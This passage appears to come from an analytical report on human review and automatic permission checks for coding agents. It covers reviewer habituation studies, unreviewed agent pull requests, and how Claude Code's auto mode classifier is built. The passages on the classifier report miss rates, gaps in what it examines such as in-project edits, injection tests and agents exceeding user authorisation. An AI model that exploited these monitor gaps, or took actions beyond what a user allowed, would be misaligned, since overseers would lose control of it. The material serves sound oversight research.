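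The record must also show that a person made the decision. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes a London start-up where, from 3 October 2026, all 263 merges into the main branch (excluding those by automated bots) had an approval from an account other than the author's. In 71 of them, or 27 per cent, the only approval came from a coding agent using Manji's account. Manji had made some of these decisions and left others to the agent, but nobody recorded which. An approval rate computed from these records would therefore partly reflect the agent's decisions. Giving agents their own accounts would at least show who submitted each approval.

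### Four hundred reviewers over seven months

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of how scrutiny changes over months. The researchers used AIDev, a public collection of pull requests by coding agents, and selected the 400 people who had reviewed at least ten of them between January and July 2025. These people wrote 11,429 reviews, with a median of 17 each. The researchers divided each person's reviews into ten parts, from earliest to latest.

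Reviewers approved 27.9 per cent of pull requests in the first part and 42.4 per cent in the last. Requests for changes fell from 11.2 to 5.6 per cent. Inline comments, which reviewers attach to particular lines of code, fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review, and their word count fell from 18.6 to 13.5. The median time from opening a pull request to its review rose from 3.9 hours in the first half of each person's reviews to 13.5 hours in the second.

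The change is less dramatic than these figures suggest. The remaining reviews, about 61 per cent at the start and 52 per cent at the end, contained comments but no verdict. More than half of the rise in approvals therefore corresponds to a fall in reviews without a verdict rather than a fall in requests for changes. The rise of 14.5 percentage points is also the difference between the two extremes, while the difference between the first and second halves is 6.7 points.

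The data also can't be used to identify which reviewers changed. Approval rose for 52 per cent of them, fell for 28 per cent and stayed the same for 20 per cent. The individual shifts had a standard deviation of 25 points, but chance alone would produce about 23 for someone with 17 reviews and a typical approval rate. Yu and colleagues suggest dashboards that show reviewers their own approval trend next to data on later defects, but for most of these 400 people that trend would have been mainly noise.

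The researchers checked three other explanations. One was that something had changed for all reviewers during 2025. They fitted a separate regression for each of 343 reviewers, with the date and the number of earlier reviews as predictors. Approval rose with experience for 65 per cent of them, and with the date for only 46 per cent. This is weak evidence, because the date and the number of reviews always rise together, and 17 reviews are hardly enough to separate their effects.

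The median size of the agents' pull requests stayed flat, so they did not become easier to approve by getting smaller. They may still have become simpler or better in other ways.

The third check used human-written pull requests from the same projects. In January, reviewers approved 30.7 per cent of the agents' pull requests and 37.8 per cent of the human ones. By June they approved 29.1 per cent of the human ones and were about 10 points more likely to approve an agent's. So reviewers did not become more lenient towards everybody. But improvements in the agents' code could also produce this pattern, and all four main agents received updates in 2025.

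### Earned trust, backlog or habituation

Yu and colleagues discuss three possible explanations for their results. Reviewers may have learned that the agents deserve more trust, had too much to review, or stopped paying attention after many uneventful reviews. A team could tell these explanations apart with a fuller record.

| | Earned trust | Backlog | Habituation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty changes that arrive | Fewer | As many as before | As many as before |
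| Share of faults that the reviewer misses | About the same | Rises in busy weeks, falls in quiet ones | Rises with the number of reviews, even in quiet weeks |
| Active reading time | Falls mainly for work the agent does well | Falls when the queue is long | Falls for all kinds of agent change |
| Human-written changes | Reviewed as before | Also reviewed hastily | Affected less, if they look different |
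| First days after a holiday | No difference | Worse, because requests have piled up | Better for a while |

The longer waits suggest a backlog, but pull requests that waited longer were not detectably more likely to be approved, and overloaded reviewers would probably have approved human-written changes with little scrutiny too. Waiting time also includes nights, weekends and other work, so it does not measure how long anybody spent reading.

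Yu and colleagues favour habituation, combined with a growing workload, as the explanation. Their main argument is that reviewers whose approval rates rose more also tended to cut their comments more, with a correlation of −0.56. They argue that reviewers who had merely learned to trust the agents would have approved more but inspected just as closely.

This argument has two weaknesses. First, comments record what reviewers found rather than how hard they looked, and reviewers naturally comment less on changes they approve. If a reviewer writes two comments on every change they hold back and none on those they approve, a rise in approvals from 30 to 40 per cent cuts comments by 14 per cent without any change in reading. Second, it is sensible to inspect less when the agent has improved. Under the earlier rule that every 30 seconds of reading halves the remaining risk, a reviewer should read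 for 30 seconds less if the proportion of faulty changes halves.

The published data do not measure the quality of the agents' code, so the rise in immediate approvals could reflect better code, less careful review, or both. For example, if half of an agent's pull requests are sound, and a reviewer immediately approves 50 per cent of the sound ones and 6 per cent of the faulty ones, the immediate approval rate is 28 per cent. That rate rises to 42 per cent if the reviewer stays just as careful but 82 per cent of the pull requests are now sound. It also rises to 42 per cent if the code stays the same but the reviewer starts to immediately approve 34 per cent of the faulty ones. Fewer than 3 per cent of the immediately approved changes are faulty in the first case, and 40 per cent in the second.

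*Beyond Lexical Metrics*, a September 2026 follow-up by two of the same researchers and a new co-author, examined the wording of 10,104 inline comments by the same reviewers. If reviewers had stopped paying close attention, their comments might have become vaguer or more repetitive. The researchers measured variety of vocabulary, information content, references to specific code, and whether comments requested action. Reviewers commented less often, but none of the four measures declined, and the average comment stayed at about 17 or 18 words. This counts somewhat against habituation, although a reviewer who skims nine changes and reads the tenth carefully could produce the same pattern.

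Wording is also a poor early warning, because changes in approval tended to come before changes in how specific the comments were, and seldom after. The follow-up recommends using a language model's numerical representation of each reviewer's comments, which did detect a drift in individual style. But when the task was to guess whether a set of comments came from the later half of a reviewer's history, the best classifier scored 0.74 on a standard accuracy measure (F1), compared with 0.71 for always answering "later". Style can also drift because a reviewer has moved to a different part of the project. The follow-up acknowledges that defect rates after merging would be the cleanest test. Those would help a great deal, but they depend on both how many faults reach review and how many the reviewer misses, so somebody would still have to estimate the first number.

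### How many agent pull requests nobody reviews

Another measure of scrutiny is the share of pull requests merged without human review, which has fallen for those written by agents. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) tracked 2,860 public projects that had received pull requests from both people and agents. In mid-2025, more than half of the agents' merged pull requests had no human review. By February 2026 the share was about 12 per cent, slightly below the 14 per cent for human-written ones.

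Agarwal and colleagues write that the decline in unreviewed merges runs opposite to the habituation result, but both can be true. Yu and colleagues studied how people decide when they do review, and their data end in July 2025, about when the decline begins. If a project starts to require human review before every merge, its share of unreviewed merges falls to zero even if each new review is a single click.

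The measured rate of independent review also depends on who counts as a reviewer. Averaged over projects and the whole period from May 2025, 40.1 per cent of the agents' pull requests had been examined only by the developer who had started the agent. If that developer counts as the author, about 25 per cent had an independent reviewer, compared with 48 per cent of human-written ones. If the agent counts as the author, the figure is about 66 per cent. The distinction matters because the developer who gave the instructions can notice that the agent strayed from them, but is badly placed to notice a mistake in the instructions.

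Reviewers were also selective. Humans left 69 per cent of the agents' changes to tests unreviewed, along with 41 per cent of their restructurings of existing code and 25 per cent of their bug fixes. Skipping review of test changes saves time but is risky, because reviewers of later changes will rely on those tests passing.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) provides newer figures, up to June 2026, from more than 2,000 repositories of organisations that develop AI. It counts only reviews by a human other than the pull request's author. About 80 per cent of merged pull requests without detectable AI use had such a review. The rate was typically 8 points lower for those with detectable AI use, so roughly 28 per cent of them had no second person reviewing. The gap disappeared when each contributor had equal weight. Coverage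 was lowest for 42 accounts that used automation to merge 300 or more pull requests in at least one quarter. Fewer than 30 per cent of their pull requests had a human reviewer.

Other counts differ mainly because they measure different things. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found that 61.4 per cent of 33,596 agent pull requests from 2025 had no review of any kind, but their count included pull requests that were never merged. In projects that also had human-written pull requests, a human took part in reviewing 30 per cent of the agent-written ones and 31 per cent of the human-written ones, so most of the apparent neglect came from differences between projects. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* (2026) reports that 44.3 per cent of merges in May and June 2026 had no human reviewer other than the author, but its sample was only 230 pull requests.

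The number of comments per line is more worrying than the share of changes reviewed. Bodkin and colleagues report that by June 2026, human comments per line had fallen to 36 per cent of their early-2024 level for changes with AI use and to 46 per cent for the others. Because the decline affects both groups, it can't be purely a reaction to agents' code, although the second group must contain some AI-written code that the researchers failed to detect. Over the same period, the median regular contributor's code output rose by 183 per cent. Roughly, 2.83 times as much code with 46 per cent as many comments per line means 30 per cent more comments in total. Reviewers may therefore be working harder but examining each line less closely, which fits a backlog better than habituation.

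Other evidence suggests that reviewers still scrutinise agents' code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-generated code went through 11.8 per cent more rounds of review than human-written code. The extra rounds can also mean that the code needed more correction.

### Checking each step or stepping in when needed

Long-run data on permission prompts come mainly from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Among Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20 per cent of sessions ran with full automatic approval, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40 per cent. Interruptions also increased, from 5 per cent of turns among users with around 10 sessions to about 9 per cent among more experienced users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped.

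Anthropic interprets this as a change of method: experienced users stop checking each action and instead watch the agent, stepping in when something goes wrong. It adds that the software asked for approval by default at the time, so some users may just have been changing a setting they disliked. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* counters that experienced users don't intervene much more often. The increase is only four turns in a hundred, and some of it may replace refusals, since users who aren't prompted for approval can't redirect the agent by refusing an action and have to interrupt it instead.

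The comparison also can't separate the effect of experience from differences between the people who gain it. The data cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by February 2026 had averaged about five a day. These users may have preferred automatic approval from the start. The pattern was different among Anthropic's own staff, whose interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session from August to December 2025 while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The number of interventions, like the approval rate, therefore depends on how good the agent is.

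Whether the change amounts to erosion depends on what the agent can do before the user reacts. A user who interrupts an agent after it has spent ten minutes rewriting the wrong file can restore the old version and lose little, but an agent that deletes a database in one second has finished before anyone can interrupt. In a separate sample of nearly a million tool calls through Anthropic's public API, 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible. For most of the others, stepping in when needed is a reasonable substitute for approval, provided the user is watching. For an irreversible call, replacing approval with interruption removes the user's only chance to refuse. Interruption counts can't show whether users were watching, so a team should also record how often harm occurred in a turn that nobody interrupted.

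The curve may look different now that new users on several of Anthropic's plans start with the automatic check.

### Reading one reviewer's record

Suppose a reviewer, Mara, reviews 200 pull requests from the same agent in each of two successive quarters. Each quarter, a colleague who doesn't know her decisions examines a random sample of 100 of them, as originally submitted, and notes which had a fault that should have blocked approval.

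| | First quarter | Second quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Approved at first review | 30% | 44% |
| Inline comments per review | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Median active reading time | 9 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Median waiting time | 3 hours | 3 hours |
| Approved changes that needed a fix within 60 days | 5 of 60 | 20 of 88 |
| Faulty changes in the colleague's sample | 40 of 100 | 38 of 100 |
| Faulty changes that Mara approved | 4 of 40 | 15 of 38 |

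The first three rows fit both earned trust and habituation, but the colleague's sample helps distinguish between them. If Mara's trust were earned, fewer faulty changes would be arriving, but their share is almost the same as before. She now approves 39 per cent of the faulty changes, up from 10 per cent, and a difference that large would occur by chance less than once in a hundred times. Her scrutiny has fallen, and the later fixes also support this conclusion.

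The same approval rate could have had an innocent explanation. If the colleague had found only 15 faulty changes in the second quarter, and Mara had approved 2 of them and 42 of the 85 sound ones, her approval rate would still have been 44 per cent. Her shorter reading time would then be sensible, and making her read for longer would waste her time.

At 15 minutes per change, the colleague spends 25 hours a quarter on this check. A team can spend less time by sampling a few changes from every reviewer, but it then learns about the team as a whole and not about Mara.

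The waiting time stayed steady, so a backlog of reviews is unlikely, but a deadline on other work could still have shortened her reading. Her manager can check this by looking at weeks when she had little other work. If she still reads for only four minutes in those weeks, but catches more faults in the first days after a holiday, habituation is the likely cause. If a holiday makes no difference, she probably trusts the agent more than its work justifies, and the best remedy is to show her the 15 faulty changes she approved.

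## Deciding which actions go to a person and which to an automatic check

Once a team knows roughly what its reviewers catch, it can decide which actions deserve their attention. For each action, the team can have the software run it without asking, block it, let an automatic check decide, or escalate it to a person.

### Sorting actions

The choice depends mainly on whether somebody can undo the action, how much harm it could do, and whether the reviewer has relevant information that the software lacks. Moving the web shop's order records provides examples of all four options.

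| Action | Can somebody undo it? | Possible harm | What the developer may know and the software does not | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the shop's code | Nothing to undo | Very small | Nothing | Run |
| Editing code inside the project | Yes | Small | Nothing that can't wait for the pull request | Run |
| Running a script the agent has written | Sometimes | Medium | Usually nothing | Automatic check |
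| Publishing customer records | No | Very large | Nothing that would make it right | Block |
| E-mailing customers about the move | No | Medium | Whether the support team is ready for replies | Escalate |
| Deleting the old order records | No | Very large | Whether the accountants still use them | Escalate |

A team that wants a finer scale for harm can use the five-level scale in *Risk-Aware Reranking for Agentic Tool Retrieval* (2026). Level 1 covers tools that only read, level 2 minor reversible actions, level 3 lasting changes and access to sensitive data, level 4 irreversible actions and system-wide permissions, and level 5 large-scale harm. Three language models rate each tool separately, and a person reviews a tool only if the ratings differ by two levels or more. For coding agents, it makes more sense to rate each action instead of each tool, because the same shell can list a folder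 or erase a disk.

Teams easily forget to ask what the reviewer knows. If the danger is visible in the command itself, a person has no advantage over the software. In Anthropic's trial, people caught 13.6 per cent of such commands, while the automatic check caught 89 per cent. A person is useful when the right answer depends on something that nobody has written down. For example, when an agent asks to delete old order records, the developer may know that the accountants need them until the end of the quarter. If the developer doesn't know this either, asking achieves little, and the team would do better to make the deletion reversible by keeping a backup for a few months.

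Blocking suits actions that an agent should almost never take. It has little downside, because a person with a good reason can still take the action by hand.

### A model of the tiring reviewer

How many actions a team should escalate depends on how quickly its reviewers get worse. Turan models this with a reviewer whose reliability r, the probability of catching a dangerous action, depends on the load, the number of requests they have already had to review:

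r = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, load − C))

C is the reviewer's capacity. With C requests or fewer, the reviewer catches everything. Each request beyond C lowers reliability by 2 percentage points, to a minimum of 20 per cent.

Suppose a reviewer has a capacity of 25 requests on a day with 100 actions, and the dangerous actions are spread evenly among them. If the software escalates all 100, the reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first 25 requests, an average of 59 per cent in the next 40, and 20 per cent in the last 35, or about 56 per cent overall. If the software escalates only the 40 most suspicious actions, and these include 80 per cent of the dangerous ones, the reviewer catches 94 per cent of the dangerous actions they see. That is about 75 per cent of all dangerous actions, so the system is safer when the software escalates fewer requests.

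This result depends on the software being able to tell dangerous actions from safe ones. If it picked the 40 actions at random, they would contain only 40 per cent of the dangerous ones, and the reviewer would catch 38 per cent of all dangerous actions. Escalating 40 actions catches more dangerous actions than escalating all 100 only if those 40 include at least 59 per cent of the dangerous ones.

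Turan ran the model on the 125 test actions, using a language model to score each action's risk, and looked for the escalation rate that let the fewest dangerous actions through.

| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to escalate | Dangers that get through at the best share | Dangers that get through if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
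| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The best shares are no guide to an ordinary working day, because most of the test actions needed approval or blocking.

The formula's weakest assumption is that a fresh reviewer is perfect. Anthropic's testers caught only about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session. Turan concedes that the assumption is optimistic and defends only the shape of the curve, which follows from assumed fatigue, not from observations of people. The idea of a tiring reviewer comes from *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* by Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026). Their version is a little more realistic because the simulated reviewer improves during a short warm-up before declining. In the three examples they plot, accuracy starts at 80 or 90 per cent, peaks between 90 and 100, and falls towards a floor between 50 and 70. But they tested the method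 on sorting images, and they too assumed the fatigue curve instead of measuring it.

Replacing the perfect reviewer with one who resembles Anthropic's testers changes the results considerably. The second row of this table assumes that the reviewer's reliability starts at 17 per cent and falls to 5 per cent over the same 40 requests as in Turan's model. The third row assumes no decline.

| Reviewer | Dangers caught if all 100 actions are escalated | Dangers caught if the 40 most suspicious are escalated |
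|---|---|---|
| 100% when fresh, falling to 20% | 56% | 75% |
| 17% when fresh, falling to 5% | 10% | 13% |
| 17% throughout | 17% | 14% |

Escalating less is safer only if reviewers get worse as requests accumulate, and Anthropic's trial could not establish that they do. Even if they don't, the 60 extra requests raise the catch rate by only 3 points.

In Turan's model, the 60 unescalated actions also run unexamined, but a team could give them to an automatic check. Suppose the check catches 83 per cent of dangers wherever they occur. If Turan's reviewer handles the 40 suspicious actions and the check handles the rest, together they catch about 92 per cent. With the reviewer who catches only 17 per cent, they catch about 30 per cent, far less than the 83 per cent the check would catch if it examined all 100 actions alone. The check should therefore examine the escalated actions too, unless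 the team's reviewers have shown that they do better than the check.

### Disagreement about what is risky

Sorting by risk assumes that people agree on what is risky. Turan measured agreement among the three reviewers played by a language model with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when reviewers agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. The score was 0.52, usually described as moderate agreement. The cautious and compliance-focused reviewers agreed fairly well (0.71 on a similar measure for pairs), while the pragmatic reviewer agreed much less with either (0.42 and 0.47). But this shows only that a model answers differently when told to be cautious than when told to be pragmatic, which is weak evidence of how much real reviewers differ.

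Studies with human raters give mixed evidence on how reliably people can judge whether an action was authorised. In *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), three volunteers judged whether the user had authorised each of 106 changes that an office assistant might make. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.63, and they answered "unsure" in 75 of 318 ratings. On 28 of the changes, no majority said yes or no. On the other 78, the majority matched the researchers' own answer 92 per cent of the time, so the difficulty lay mostly in a minority of unclear cases.

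In *AgentBoundary* (2026), human raters gave an agent's tool calls the same risk score, on a scale from 0 to 3, in 91.5 per cent of comparisons. This figure makes no allowance for chance. Two raters who each label a random 95 per cent of calls harmless will agree about 90 per cent of the time without looking at any of them. Counting scores one point apart as agreement raised the figure only to 91.7 per cent, so nearly all the disagreements were by two points or more.

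A team can measure how much its members disagree by having several of them label the same 50 actions independently. If they disagree about a particular kind of action, no threshold will settle the question, and someone with authority has to write a rule.

### How Claude Code's auto mode works

According to Anthropic's March account and its current configuration guide, Claude Code's automatic check, called auto mode, handles an action in these steps.

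1. Fixed rules apply first. A deny rule blocks the action, an ask rule sends it to the user, and a narrow allow-rule lets it run. Tools that only read or search files also run.
2. Edits to files inside the project run without further examination, on the grounds that the user can review and undo them later.
3. A classifier examines nearly everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project. It receives the user's messages, the project's written instructions and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic withholds the agent's own explanations, so that a persuasive one cannot sway the decision, and the output of tools, which may contain hostile text.
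4. A fast first stage answers yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags the action, a second stage reasons about it before deciding.
5. If the classifier blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer route. Three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, return the decision to the user. If the agent is running unattended, with nobody to ask, the session ends.

The classifier works from more than twenty default rules. They cover destroying data or sending it outside the organisation, weakening security (such as by switching off logs), running code or using passwords that the agent has no reason to trust, and bypassing review or interfering with other people's work. Most are soft rules, which the user can override by asking for the exact action. For example, the agent may overwrite the shared history of the code if the user explicitly tells it to, but not if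 the user only says "Clean up the repo". The user cannot override the built-in hard rule against sending data outside. A team can add its own rules of both kinds in ordinary prose.

In step 5, the number of blocks determines when control returns to the user, regardless of the possible harm. Safe actions rarely trigger this return. If the check wrongly blocks 0.4 per cent of them, a session would need about 5,000 safe actions to produce twenty false alarms. But a single disastrous command that the classifier allows never reaches a person. The rule detects an agent that keeps trying to do something the check forbids. A team that wants a person to see particular high-stakes actions has to add ask rules for them.

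Anthropic first offered auto mode as a research preview on one plan, according to its *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Auto mode became the default on several plans in August 2026, and Anthropic has since made it the starting mode for all interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor, unless a user or administrator has chosen another. Most Claude Code users now have to opt in to approving each action. Anthropic staff told the programmer and blogger Simon Willison that almost everybody at the company uses auto mode. Vorwerck reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the earlier default.

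### How often the check is wrong

Anthropic tested the check in March on 10,000 ordinary actions by its own employees' agents and on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone further than the user wanted. The complete check wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of the ordinary actions and missed 17 per cent of the excessive ones. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9 to 30 per cent. The check also missed 5.7 per cent of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside the company.

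Anthropic's August account also describes a test by Apollo Research, a company that studies AI safety. Apollo inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions and shared some of the successful ones, and Anthropic strengthened the check. The check's miss rate then fell from 12 to 7 per cent, and the check also improved on attacks Anthropic had never seen. The August account doesn't give a new false-alarm rate.

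It also reports that none of 720 attempts to hijack the agent through hostile text succeeded against each of three Claude models with auto mode on. This is little evidence of the check's effect, because such attempts succeeded only 0.09 per cent of the time against Anthropic's latest models without it. At that rate, one would expect about two successes in the 2,160 trials without the check.

Independent researchers got very different results when they tested the check on ambiguous requests. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 requests of the kind people give to agents that manage computer systems, such as "cancel my stale job for ticket 4812". The simulated system also contained similar jobs that belonged to other people or had to keep running. The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something, and a language model judged that 142 of them went beyond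 what the user had authorised. Auto mode let 115 of those 142 through.

In November, Yang, Zhou and colleagues repeated the test with a newer version of Claude Code, with Codex and with Alibaba's coding agent Qwen Code (*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, 2026).

| Test | Dangerous or unauthorised actions missed | Acceptable actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
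| Anthropic, March, real actions | 17% | 0.4% |
| Anthropic, August, after Apollo's attacks | 7% | Not published |
| Ji and colleagues, all actions | 81% | 20% |
| Ji and colleagues, actions the classifier examined | 70% | 32% |
| Yang and colleagues, Claude Code | 54% | 37% |
| Yang and colleagues, Codex | 93% | 10% |
| Yang and colleagues, Qwen Code | 80% | 31% |

The two rows for Ji and colleagues differ because 93 of the 253 actions were edits to files inside the project, which the classifier does not examine. Some of those files held the system's records of jobs and stored data, so changing them had real effects. Anthropic exempts these edits because users can undo them, which is true of source code but not of records that other systems act on immediately. A team whose project folder contains such records should move them elsewhere or write a rule that protects them.

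The classifier blocked 30 per cent of the unauthorised actions it examined and 32 per cent of the authorised ones, so it did no better than blocking at random. Its d′ was about zero, compared with about 3.6 calculated from Anthropic's March figures.

The fall in the miss rate from 70 to 54 per cent between April and November may not reflect a real improvement in the check. The later figure rests on only 24 actions, and when Yang and colleagues submitted the same 24 again, Claude Code missed 10 one time and 16 another. The agent itself seems to have improved more. On the same 128 tasks, it sent the classifier 91 unauthorised actions in April and 24 in November, although the two studies labelled actions somewhat differently.

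### Why clear and ambiguous dangers give different results

There are two kinds of missed mistake. Some are apparent from the command itself, such as an agent trying to publish a password, and a check needs only general knowledge to recognise them. Others depend on what the user meant. For example, a command that deletes a colleague's files looks the same as one that deletes the user's own, so the command alone doesn't show whether the action is acceptable.

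Yang and colleagues traced most of the failures to this lack of information. Of 143 unauthorised actions, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. In one case, the user asked the agent to remove old experiment files belonging to a range of tickets, without saying whose files it could remove. The benchmark's answer key allowed it to remove only the user's own files, but the check approved deleting someone else's.

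Calling this an error by the check is somewhat unfair, since a careful colleague who saw only the request might also have approved the deletion, though they might instead have asked for clarification. The volunteers in *Task Success Is Not Enough* agreed that the agent needed to ask for clarification in 10 of 13 tasks designed to be ambiguous, and that it did not need to in 40 of 48 others. People can therefore often recognise that a request is unclear without knowing what was meant, and a check that can only allow or block has no good option in such cases.

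Yang and colleagues then added one sentence to each request stating the limits and resubmitted the same actions. For example, one sentence said the agent could delete only files in the development area that belonged to the user Alex and to a particular component.

| | Missed before | Missed after | Acceptable actions blocked before | Acceptable actions blocked after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
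| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Both kinds of error fell together, which moving a threshold can't achieve. The extra sentence also helped the agents, which proposed no unauthorised actions in 384 complete runs that included it.

A more capable model did not make the sentence unnecessary. With stronger models from the same companies, Codex and Qwen Code missed slightly more than before. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 to 1, but only because the stronger model refused to answer in the second stage and the software treats a refusal as a block. With the stronger model, Claude Code also blocked 134 of 224 acceptable actions in another set of tasks, up from 23.

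The sentences came from the answer key, so they contained exactly the rule each case required. Real teams will forget some rules and let others go out of date, so the improvement will be smaller. The approach is still promising because a developer has to write "delete only files that belong to the person who asked" only once, whereas a reviewer would have to remember it at every prompt. Claude Code's classifier reads the project's instruction file, so a team can put such rules there.

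Anthropic's analysis of its misses in March fits this explanation. In most of those it examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For instance, it treated a user's request to "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite the shared history. The same weakness affects a small share of ordinary work and nearly all of the stress test. A team's own miss rate therefore depends on how often its requests leave the limits unstated, and neither 17 nor 81 per cent is the check's true rate.

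An automatic check can still approve unauthorised actions when the limits are stated. Codex rates both how clearly the user authorised an action and how much harm it could do. In one run with the limits stated, it rated 76 of 84 unauthorised actions as poorly authorised. It blocked all 46 of these that it considered high-risk, but approved 16 of the 30 it considered medium-risk. For 15 of those 16, the reasons it gave included that the action was small, limited or reversible. A team that sorts its actions by reversibility would reason in the same way. It is a mistake to let a low estimate of harm override an explicit limit, because the person who set the limit may have had a reason that the machine has no information about.

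### The trade-off moves into the machine

Hollnagel remarked that machines make efficiency-thoroughness trade-offs only to the extent that someone has designed them to. A classifier doesn't get bored, but it can still trade thoroughness for speed, because its designers decide in advance how much examination each action gets.

In Anthropic's auto mode, edits inside the project skip the classifier so that the check doesn't slow routine coding. The classifier's first stage answers in a single word because reasoning about every action would be slow and expensive. Users can turn on a setting that sends every shell command to the classifier, including those an allow-rule would have let through. This makes the check more thorough, but each command takes longer.

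The largest trade-off is between the two stages. On its own, the first stage misses only 6.6 per cent of the excessive actions but blocks 8.5 per cent of ordinary ones. With the second stage, false alarms fall to 0.4 per cent and misses rise to 17 per cent. At a base rate of one in 2,000, this is what happens in 200,000 actions, of which 100 are dangerous:

| | Dangerous actions stopped | Safe actions stopped |
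|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 93 | 17,000 |
| Both stages | 83 | 800 |

The second stage lets through about 10 more dangerous actions and prevents about 16,200 false alarms, or roughly 1,560 false alarms for each additional dangerous action. If a false alarm wastes one minute, the second stage is worthwhile as long as a dangerous action causes less than 26 hours of damage on average. If a false alarm wastes only ten seconds, because the agent finds another route, the limit drops to a little over 4 hours. Anthropic has chosen one setting for all its users, whether they work on hobby projects or payment systems.

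Computing cost also affects the choice. Since August, subscribers no longer pay for the extra text that the classifier processes, so Anthropic pays for a more thorough check, while users bear most of the loss when the check misses something. This gives Anthropic a reason to check less than its users would want. Protecting its reputation is a reason to check more, and its published results don't show which reason is stronger.

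The same choice arises with permissions an agent receives at the start of a task. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) compared classifiers that predict which permissions a task needs. RoBERTa-large, a small model trained for the purpose, granted fewer unnecessary permissions than Claude Haiku, a general model that had seen only a few examples. But it also withheld at least one necessary permission in 21 per cent of tasks, compared with 11 per cent for Haiku. A third classifier looked safe mainly because it granted few permissions, and it withheld a necessary one in 43 per cent of tasks. The paper recommends RoBERTa-large where the classifier only observes and Haiku where a missing permission would stop the work.

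A team could try to catch the 10 extra dangerous actions by sending a person every action that the first stage flags and the second stage clears. For a developer whose agent takes 200 actions a day, that means about 16 requests a day, or 8 minutes of reading at 30 seconds each. A reviewer who catches 60 per cent of the dangerous actions would stop six more in 1,000 working days, with about 22 hours of reading for each one stopped. If the reviewer catches only 17 per cent, that rises to about 76 hours. The lower catch rate may well be more realistic, because only one in 1,560 of these requests is dangerous, which is almost as rare as before any sorting.

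If the blocked actions went to a person instead, about one in eleven would be dangerous and the developer would see fewer than one blocked action a day, so neither the rarity of dangerous actions nor a lack of time would be a problem. But the reviewer can only reverse blocks, which lets safe actions through and may let dangerous ones through too. If the reviewer catches 60 per cent of the 83 blocked dangerous actions, the other 33 go ahead. Letting the agent look for another route first, as auto mode does, avoids most of this risk.

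### Predicting what the user would decide

A model can try to predict whether a particular user would allow an action, rather than judge whether the action is dangerous. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried this for personal data in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*. They asked 205 people which information an assistant could share in various imagined situations, such as giving a travel service their date of birth to book a flight. Their model based its predictions on each person's earlier answers and the answers of similar people.

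The software predicted 85.1 per cent of decisions correctly, and 94.4 per cent of those for which its confidence was high. Its accuracy was 66.9 per cent for a person with no earlier answers, and answers from one to four earlier requests improved this by 10.8 per cent. The confidence score can serve as the rule for escalation, with the software deciding high-confidence requests and referring the rest to the person. Each answer the person gives then reduces the number of later requests referred to them.

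Predicting approvals from a user's past decisions works best where the user's preference is itself the right answer. Only the user can decide whether they mind sharing their date of birth, although participants in this study often granted more or less than was appropriate. Past decisions are poor evidence of whether a shell command will destroy a database, which is a question of fact. A model that always predicted "approve" would match users' decisions on 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts but would not catch any harmful actions.

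Training a check on reviewers' approvals could also make their bad habits permanent. Turan suggests that a check could adjust its thresholds using the record of what reviewers approve and refuse. If reviewers have been approving without reading, the check will learn to let those actions through, and reviewers will no longer see the prompts where they could have noticed the mistake. A team that adjusts a check this way should use decisions that reviewers had enough time to make, and test the adjusted check on known dangers before relying on it.

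### What should still go to a person

Anthropic still recommends that people review an agent's high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on. Its March account also warned that auto mode cannot simply replace careful human review of such changes. Some of its customers already work this way. Vorwerck describes an engineer at the payroll company Gusto who leaves auto mode and verifies each action by hand when a session touches live systems. At Garner Health, a manager configured the check not to approve messages to other people, and an engineer at Nuro reads the agent's reviews of colleagues' code before they go out. Mistakes in live systems can cause large and permanent harm, and the software has very little information about the relationships involved in messages to colleagues.

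This advice and Anthropic's finding that its check catches far more than people do can both be right, though they may seem to conflict. Comparing the losses from the four options shows when this is so. The probabilities and losses below are invented. For the routine command, the check has the error rates from Anthropic's March test, and a reviewer who reads for 30 seconds catches 60 per cent of dangerous actions and refuses 6 per cent of safe ones. For the deletion, the check has the error rates from the stress test, because it has no information about the accountants. The reviewer knows about them, takes five minutes, catches 90 per cent of dangerous deletions and refuses 5 per cent of safe ones.

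| | Routine command | Deleting the old order records |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that it is dangerous | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 20 |
| Loss if it goes wrong | 40 hours | 400 hours |
| Cost of a needless refusal | 2 minutes | 4 hours |
| Expected cost of running it | 1.2 minutes | 20 hours |
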